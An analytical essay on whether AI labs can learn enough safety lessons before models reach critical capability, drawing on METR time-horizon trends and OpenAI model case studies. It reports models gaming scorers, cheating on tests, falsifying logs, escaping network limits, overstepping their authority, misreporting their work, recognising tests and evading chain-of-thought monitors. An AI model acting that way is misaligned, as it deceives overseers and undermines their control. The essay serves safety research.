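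A learning round takes longer than the gap between two releases, since the lab has to find a failure, correct it and check the correction on a later model. OpenAI took perhaps six weeks to repair its long-running model. The next release might be up to two months away, and testing it takes a few weeks more. METR, for example, had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, and a full run of its usual test suite takes at least one to two weeks. These steps add up to about four months, the round length assumed from here on. This estimate may be too low because it leaves out the time before anyone notices the failure, or too high if a suitable model is ready sooner.

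| Unit | Interval | Number in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's named releases | About 2 months | 8 |
| Anthropic's Opus releases | About 3.5 months or less | At least 4 |
| Generations, using GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra as a stand-in | 13 months | 1 |
| Completed learning rounds | 4 months (assumed) | 4 |

Completed rounds matter most for safety because only they show that a correction has worked. But if a failure might return with a new pretraining run, the lab has to wait for the next generation to be sure, and the number of completed rounds is closer to one.

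March 2028 may also be the wrong end date. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, which would leave time for one to three of these four-month rounds. Zvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He adds that a plan is bad if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback for a later date.

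### How far capability moves during a round

METR's *time horizon* gives a rough measure of how much models differ between the start and end of a round, which the number of rounds doesn't show. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR gives a model well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

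A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. An AI agent usually finishes them several times faster. A model with this horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

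Let d be the time in which the horizon doubles, and c the length of a round, both in months. The horizon then grows during one round by the factor

g = 2^(c/d).

An assumed doubling time of d = 4 months is close to several recent estimates. At that rate, the horizon would double in each of the four-month rounds assumed above. If a round took only two months, the same as the gap between OpenAI's releases, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, per round, and eight rounds would fit in the 16 months. Over one 13-month generation, it would grow by a factor of 2^(13/4), or about 9.5.

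Releasing models more often makes each step smaller but doesn't change the total growth in the horizon. Eight steps of about 1.4 multiply to 16, and so does one step of 9.5 followed by three more months of growth. A lab that released a model every week would release about 69 before April 2028, each with a horizon only 4 per cent longer than the last. If a learning round still took four months, the lab would check each correction about 17 releases later, on a model with twice the horizon of the one it had studied.

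Small steps can still give a lab earlier warning of a failure, but the warning helps only if the lab stops, or if it corrects the failure faster than the horizon grows.

### Rival estimates of the doubling time

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster doubling time at four months. It also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though the horizons differed widely.

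METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of tasks. It put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The shorter doubling times in later periods may mean that progress has sped up, but those periods also contain fewer models, and the choice of tasks has a large effect. With the old tasks, METR's figure for the period since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper.

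The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's general capability, offers a partial check. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its internal version of the index, calculates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of about 4.3 and 3.7 months. The check is not fully independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

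The next table uses these doubling times. Its last column assumes that critical capability is four doublings away and that a learning round takes four months.

| Doubling time, d | Growth in 2 months | Growth in 4 months | Growth in 13 months | Rounds before four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 22 times | 2.9 |
| 4 months (assumed) | 1.4 times | 2 times | 9.5 times | 4 |
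| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 8.1 times | 4.3 |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 4 times | 6.5 |

A longer doubling time means that models change less during each learning round. It also leaves room for more rounds if the deadline is a level of capability, but not if it is a fixed date such as 31 March 2028. For safety, the relevant deadline is a level of capability, because the danger depends on what the models can do.

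### Why the recent horizons are unreliable

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The best models can now do nearly all of METR's current tasks, so METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The human times for long tasks are also mostly estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more.

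Lee cites METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart. At one doubling every four months, that is nearly 15 months of progress, almost as long as the period until the end of March 2028. So the most recent horizons can't show how far models still are from critical capability, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early in 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

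Some other errors have little effect on the forecast dates, because an error must be very large to move a date on an exponential trend very far. In March METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. At the same doubling time, a 20 per cent cut moves a forecast date by little more than a month.

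Cheating is a more awkward problem. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal METR's scoring tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR found that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. A model's capability therefore becomes harder to measure the less the model respects the limits of its task, which is the problem the measurement is supposed to help with.

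Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about how soon AI might replace a large share of knowledge workers. His main objections are that METR timed a small, biased sample of people and that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences from real work and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

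This is a strong objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a professional's job, but a weaker one to the doubling time. If benchmark tasks were always ten times easier than real ones, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the gap between benchmarks and real work changed over time.

In November METR extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, and the title is a fair summary. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still grew exponentially. Models did much worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff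 found none of the evaluations useful.

### Horizons on a lab's real work

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI agents succeed at research tasks inside the two companies. He estimates that agents at Google succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI, his estimate is about 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections from METR's benchmark give a horizon of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

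A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which greatly changes the number of learning rounds that fit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that critical capability arrives when a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person one month, or 160 working hours. If the starting point is nine hours, that threshold is about four doublings away. At four months per doubling, this leaves 16 or 17 months and four learning rounds. If the starting point is 16 minutes, the threshold is about nine doublings away, which leaves roughly three years and nine rounds.

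The doubling time also depends on how reliable the model has to be. OpenAI estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. But on the same curves the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate it would take more than a year and a half to double. These estimates are rough because they rest on only four percentages, especially the estimates for tasks far shorter than the ones measured. Still, they suggest how METR and Naam could both be partly right, if agents now sometimes succeed at much longer tasks but still fail quite often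 at short ones.

Whether this gives the labs more time depends on what makes a failure irreversible. If a harmful plan needs a hundred steps in a row to go right, reliability is the limit, and Naam's figures are reassuring. If a model can try the same attack a thousand times and needs to succeed only once, even the 50 per cent horizon is too strict a test, because a much lower success rate would be enough. The success rate in OpenAI's figures will understate progress if its researchers give the agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if the researchers learn to hand over only what the agents do well.

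### What happens if research speeds up

So far the doubling time has been constant, but AI that helps with AI research may shorten it. If K doublings remain before critical capability and research runs s times as fast as it does now, the time left is K·d/s months, where d is the current doubling time in months.

Faster research may shorten the learning round too, though probably not all of it. Let a be the part that speeds up along with research, such as writing code, analysing failures and designing a correction. Let h be the part that does not, such as watching the model in real use, or waiting for people to review evidence and make a decision. A round then takes

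c = a/s + h,

and the number of rounds that fit is

N = (K·d/s)/c.

Multiplying top and bottom by s gives the simpler form N = K·d/(a + s·h). Here s multiplies only h, so faster research reduces the number of rounds only because part of each round can't speed up with it.

This example uses assumed values of K = 4 doublings, d = 4 months and a = 2 months. The table shows three assumed values of h. The months left are the same for each, and the round length is for h = 2.

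| Speed-up, s | Months left | Round length, h = 2 | N, h = 2 | N, h = 1 | N, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 months | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 months | 1.6 | 2.7 | 8 |

With two fixed months in each round, a fourfold speed-up cuts the number of rounds from 4 to 1.6, so the lab would complete only one. The horizon would also grow by a factor of 5.7 during each round, compared with 2 at today's speed. Without the fixed months, the lab would get eight rounds at any research speed.

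Counting rounds up to a date instead of a level of capability would make the same speed-up look helpful. In 16 calendar months, with h = 2, the lab could complete 5.3 rounds at twice today's speed and 6.4 at four times. But the horizon would double 8 or 16 times, respectively, instead of 4, so the lab would be far past the level it was preparing for.

A doubled research speed is plausible, because METR judged in November that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, a doubling time taken from recent models may already include part of this speed-up, in which case also setting s = 2 in the table would count that part twice. The speed-up may also grow as models improve. If each doubling took three-quarters as long as the one before, four doublings would take about 11 months instead of 16.

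The formula assumes that AI speeds up capability research and safety research equally. If it speeds up only capability research, then at s = 4 the lab has four months left and each round still takes four months, so it has time for only one. The mismatch might also go the other way. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must speed up researchers' own work perhaps tenfold to double overall progress, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. If safety researchers got the same tenfold help while capability progress doubled, the lab would have time for 3.6 rounds instead of 2.7. But even if a fell to zero, the fixed part of each round would limit the lab to K·d/(s·h) rounds, which is two at four times today's speed.

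Much therefore depends on h, and nobody has measured it well. Some of the time that looks fixed could probably be shortened. METR's test suite involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. In practice they take one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and several people check the runs that look like cheating. Better tools could remove some of that delay, and METR is trying to speed up the process.

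Other parts of h may grow. As models take on longer tasks, a lab has to wait longer to see the outcome, unless the models also work faster. Some failures may appear only weeks into a project. It is also unclear whether AI can soon do the work that needs the most judgment. Every learning round includes designing useful evaluations, and the models in METR's November tests failed completely at this.

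### Overlapping rounds and rounds that teach many lessons

Rounds can overlap. If each round takes four months and a new one starts every two months, seven rounds finish in 16 months, compared with four rounds if each starts only after the previous one ends.

This helps only with independent problems. METR makes a similar distinction when it defines a long task. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. When safety problems emerge in sequence like this, 16 months still allow only four rounds.

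Some safety problems can be worked on in parallel, while others have to be solved in sequence. OpenAI could train its long-running model to remember instructions without first working out why it sometimes evaded security checks. But if training against a monitor teaches a model to hide its bad behaviour, the hiding begins only after that training, so the lab needs another round to find and correct it. Nobody knows how many rounds the longest chain of such problems would take. Sixteen months is probably enough for two rounds, but ten would not fit however much work the lab did in parallel.

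The other objection is that a lab can learn many lessons from one round. If it needs 40 lessons and learns ten from each model, four rounds are enough. Adding staff can raise the number learned from each model, and OpenAI's documented safety and alignment work, measured in workweeks, grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. So a small number of rounds doesn't by itself show that a lab will learn too little.

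But a lab can learn from a model only about failures that the model is capable of. Suppose a failure first appears after three of the four remaining doublings. At today's speed and with the values assumed above, the last doubling takes four months, just long enough for one round. At four times that speed, the last doubling takes one month, but a round takes two and a half months. Even if the lab had learned about many other failures by then, it would reach critical capability before it could finish a round on this one.

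## Whether lessons from weaker models hold for stronger ones

The lessons a lab learns before its models reach critical capability help only if they still apply afterwards. Failures have to appear in weaker models while the harm is still small, and the lab has to recognise them as signs of something worse. Its corrections then have to keep working on stronger models, including the first one that could do irreversible damage. OpenAI's 2026 models provide a fairly detailed test of these requirements, but only at one company and only with failures it could still repair.

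### Why the first critical model may be different

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case against the strategy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can shut down and retrain a weak model because it can't escape or overpower them, but a strong enough model could do both. A lab therefore has to get the first model it can't control right on the first try, using only experience from models it could control. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but usually can't repair in space.

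Some space probes work the first time, so the comparison shows only that the last step is risky. The argument becomes much stronger if the difference between the two situations affects exactly what the lab is trying to learn. Suppose a model has aims that its developers would reject. While it is weak, open defiance would only get it retrained, so it serves its aims best by behaving well. Once it could defy its developers successfully, it no longer has that reason to behave. The lab would have seen good behaviour in every test and found nothing to correct. It couldn't test the dangerous situation directly, because a test in which the model really could take control would carry the same risk as the real thing.

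A correction could also fail even if the model has no hidden aims. A much stronger model has options that no earlier model had, such as running most of a lab's computers or designing its own successor. Training that taught weaker models not to delete files without permission may not teach a stronger one what it needs permission for in these situations.

### The reply from continuity

Defenders of the gradual strategy can answer that no lab will jump from a harmless model to an unstoppable one. If capability rises as smoothly as Shah and colleagues assume, the last model below critical capability will be nearly as strong as the first one above it and have nearly the same options. A model with bad aims would also have to judge correctly when it could achieve them. Labs run many copies of their models, so some copies would probably misjudge this and try too early, while the lab could still stop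 them.

Labs can also set up a *honeypot*, a fake opportunity to misbehave, such as a poorly protected server that a model could break into to cheat on its task. A model that would take a real opportunity should also take a fake one if it believes it is real.

The reply is convincing about capability, but a small gain in capability can produce a large change in behaviour if the model has been behaving well only because it expected to be caught. The reply therefore depends on the premise that a model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is testing or watching it. If that is true, its failures will show up in tests, and small steps between models will give useful warnings. Otherwise, smooth progress won't help much, because the lab will have measured only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being observed. Nobody can yet check this premise directly, but researchers can measure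 how often models recognise a test and how much their written reasoning reveals.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

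Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI had already received warnings from its own staff, from the long-running model's evasion of a security check, and from METR's finding in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved, cheated unusually often. It did not act on them in time. But METR's June tests covered a model working alone, and gave little indication that hundreds of agents would divide up the work or that some would risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

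The incident supports the continuity reply in one respect. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than the people investigating them, and they did not manage to hide what they were doing. A lab that worries about future models tampering with evidence therefore has an early example to study. But falsified records are also a problem for the strategy, because the lab learns from these same records.

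OpenAI then tested whether its next flagship model had improved. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model in September, describes a honeypot test based on the incident. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity benchmark and planted a second, forbidden target nearby that they could attack to cheat. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on this and several other tests.

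| Failure tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a forbidden target to cheat | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or refused access | 64% | 19% |
| Retrying or bypassing an action that a safety reviewer blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

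These results are good evidence for the strategy. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks, without training Astra on imitations of the incident, and the model's restraint carried over to a situation it had not seen in training. OpenAI also wrote the tests of warnings and blocked actions after Astra's training ended, so it could not have trained the model to pass them.

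The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got a much less reassuring result from its own test of the same weakness. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside its task and attacked targets on the simulated internet. It wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and, in some cases, invented identities to get the code accepted. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found Astra more likely to carry out such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's test but worse on the institute's, so the correction carried over to some new situations but not others.

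When the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra broke the rule in only 2 of 500 runs, a thirtyfold reduction. This correction took very little effort, but it works only when somebody foresees the need for a limit and writes it down. The first model with critical capability may well have options that nobody has thought to forbid.

OpenAI had also strengthened its barriers and monitoring, but on 20 September an internal model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Detection had improved since July, when the agents used their message board for days, although a model had again escaped its limits. A delay of two and a half hours seems tolerable when a model is using a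 chatbot, but it would be long for a model that could copy itself elsewhere.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has corrected the cause. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Each round of learning that needs an investigation would take that much longer, and a lab that skips it may correct only the symptoms.

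### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI can learn less from Astra's scores if the model knew it was being tested. Researchers had warned about this *evaluation awareness* a year earlier. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about principles against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions, such as concealing that it had broken a rule, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a wide range of unfamiliar tests.

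But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this belief reduced covert actions and the opposite belief increased them, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

Evaluation awareness has since increased. Apollo spent three days testing a nearly final version of Astra for the system card. In 41.1 per cent of samples, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour did not provide "substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, adds that the true rate of awareness may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier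 models.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Let e be the share of test runs in which it does so, and let r be its rate of misbehaviour in the others. The rate that the testers measure is then

m = (1 − e) × r,

and the rate they want to know is r = m / (1 − e). If the model recognises half its tests, its misbehaviour when unaware is twice the measured rate. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, it is a hundred times the measured rate. If it recognises them all, the tests reveal nothing about what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it.

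In one of Apollo's tests, models helped with simulated research on the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17 per cent. If Astra recognised 90 per cent of these tests and falsified nothing in those, its rate in the rest would be 1.7 per cent, still far below 36 per cent. It would have to recognise about 99.5 per cent of the tests to be no better than GPT-5.6 Sol when unaware, roughly twice the share in which it mentioned being tested at maximum effort. Test recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although it may explain part of it. The calculation doesn't show what Astra would do in a different situation, and Apollo's caution seems justified there.

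OpenAI tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise by basing them on real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming tool, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each produce the next response with simulated tools. A monitor rated misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, with ratings of 3 or higher covering actions such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra had 34 responses rated 3 or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

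When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being in a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer ratings of 3 than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the best evidence that the improvement was not just good behaviour under observation. But Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so even tests based on real work do not solve the problem of models recognising tests.

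Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it may have attacked partly for that reason. This would be fairly harmless if models could always tell simulations from real use, but the institute noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before breaking their limits. A model that believes it is in a test can therefore behave better or worse than it would in real use, and the lab can't easily tell which.

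Labs had plenty of warning about evaluation awareness, where models recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI now measures it in several ways. But nobody seems to have corrected it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

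Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* lets a lab see signs of a model's intentions as well as its actions. That is especially useful for detecting *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the result can look just like an honest mistake. OpenAI calls the extent to which monitors can detect such behaviour *monitorability*, and found a substantial decrease in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought.

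One reason is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, are more often nearly empty, and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tests this by asking models to follow unusual rules as they reason, such as alternating upper and lower case or thinking about something unrelated to the question. In one example, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered a history question correctly. When the chains of thought were of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed such rules 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent.

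The jump to 60.9 per cent looks less sudden when measured in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and about eightfold from there to Astra. Someone who had expected another elevenfold rise would have forecast about 68 per cent for Astra, fairly close to the actual figure. Two earlier models are too few to establish a trend, but this is roughly what the continuity reply predicts. The case also shows the limits of that reply, since a lab can foresee a problem and still not know how to prevent it. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not trained Astra directly on the content of its reasoning, and it was still looking for the cause when it released the model.

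The decline matters less when a monitor can see everything else the model does. OpenAI asked Astra to carry out a coding task while secretly sabotaging a replica of the company's systems, for example by disabling monitoring. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning. It almost never evaded a specialised monitor that saw the full record and was set to report anything suspicious. OpenAI's working system also has to decide which alerts are urgent enough to page the security team, and Astra's sabotage sometimes avoided being rated top priority. Because OpenAI had told Astra to hide its sabotage, these tests measure its ability to do so rather than its inclination.

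OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside text about something else. This probably rules out evasion on the hardest tasks for now, because Astra still has to write out its reasoning for those. But this protection weakens as models do more without written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra despite its lower monitorability because its alignment test results had improved. But some of those tests depend on monitorability, which makes the trade seem less reasonable. In the test based on employees' tasks, the monitor judged misalignment from the chain of thought, so a model that revealed less of its thinking could have received fewer bad ratings without behaving any better. The tests in which OpenAI checked what a model did, such as whether it attacked the forbidden target, avoid this problem, but evaluation awareness could still affect their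 results. Relying on alignment tests as a substitute for monitoring is risky because a lab needs monitoring to check whether those tests measure what they appear to measure.

OpenAI acknowledged that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It promised not to accept a decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it did not state the limit in the system card. Eleven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it found was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Zvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that such monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters. His claim is stronger than the results support for monitors that also see a model's actions, but the decline has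 continued since OpenAI identified the problem.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the model was an update to GPT-6 Astra and lessons from the earlier model should have carried over easily. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. The news accounts give no failure rates, so it's hard to tell how far the model had regressed.

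Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a likely reason. The model had become less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often on difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to make an agent persist through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. An obstacle can be a fault that the user wants the agent to overcome or a restriction that the user wants it to respect. Training that rewards finishing the task can teach a model to get around both. If this is the reason, a lab may have to correct the failure again each time it makes its models more persistent.

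OpenAI had ample warning of this failure from earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol and the long-running model had both bypassed restrictions, and OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra to do this much less often. The correction then weakened in the next version. However, OpenAI tested the new model, found that it had regressed and withheld it from release, which is how the strategy is meant to work. That decision had a commercial cost, and it is evidence against the charge that the company will always release whatever it builds.

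OpenAI had more success with a cheaper model from the same series. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3 per cent of a set of computer-use safety tests, compared with 17.4 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. It tried to get around warnings 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. It was also the more capable of the two, so greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model less obedient.

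GPT-6 Sol's rate of 64.4 per cent is almost the same as that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI had already sharply reduced the problem in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI revised some of its tests in September, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a lab can know how to correct a failure in one model and release another that still has it.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the passages Zvi quotes from OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. This suggests that OpenAI had undone at least some of the regression, although the comparison does not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. Infobae reports that OpenAI also improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them.

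Other lessons did not carry over fully. OpenAI had used automated attackers to train GPT-6 Astra against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The training also worked against attackers not used in it, a strong sign that the model had learned something general. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, and OpenAI had to adjust when the model refuses requests. The new model was also more likely to omit obstacles it had met from reports on its work. Similar poor reporting was one reason OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released GPT-6.2.

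GPT-6.2 is only moderately more capable than GPT-6 Astra on some measures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on one of scientific work. Corrections can therefore weaken even when the next model is only somewhat stronger. Zvi considers even the unchanged alignment scores a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 also shows more signs of recognising tests, so the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for GPT-6 Astra, though this doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 behaves worse than its scores suggest.

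## Using AI to do the safety research faster

If corrections weaken even between similar models, labs will have to repeat many of them, and the forecast dates may leave time for only a few rounds. The labs hope to learn more in that time by having AI do much of the safety research. AI already speeds up their work on capability, and in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) Anthropic asked whether its models could give alignment researchers "the same kind of uplift". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028 and expects it to advance "deep learning and alignment".

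There is decent reason to expect safety research to benefit from AI, since extra labour should help most where labour is the main shortage. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call alignment progress "bottlenecked by human researchers" because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

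### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence for the labs' hope that AI can speed up safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them retrain small models to reduce ten known failures, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
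|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
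| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, described it in a short paper, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it, and the agent then tried again. The rules barred agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on the test questions. A monitor, also built from Opus 4.8, read their code to enforce these rules.

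Chen and colleagues measured success by how far a method moved the model towards a perfect score. If u is the untrained model's score on a benchmark, v is the trained model's score, and 1 is perfect, then

share of the gap closed = (v − u) / (1 − u).

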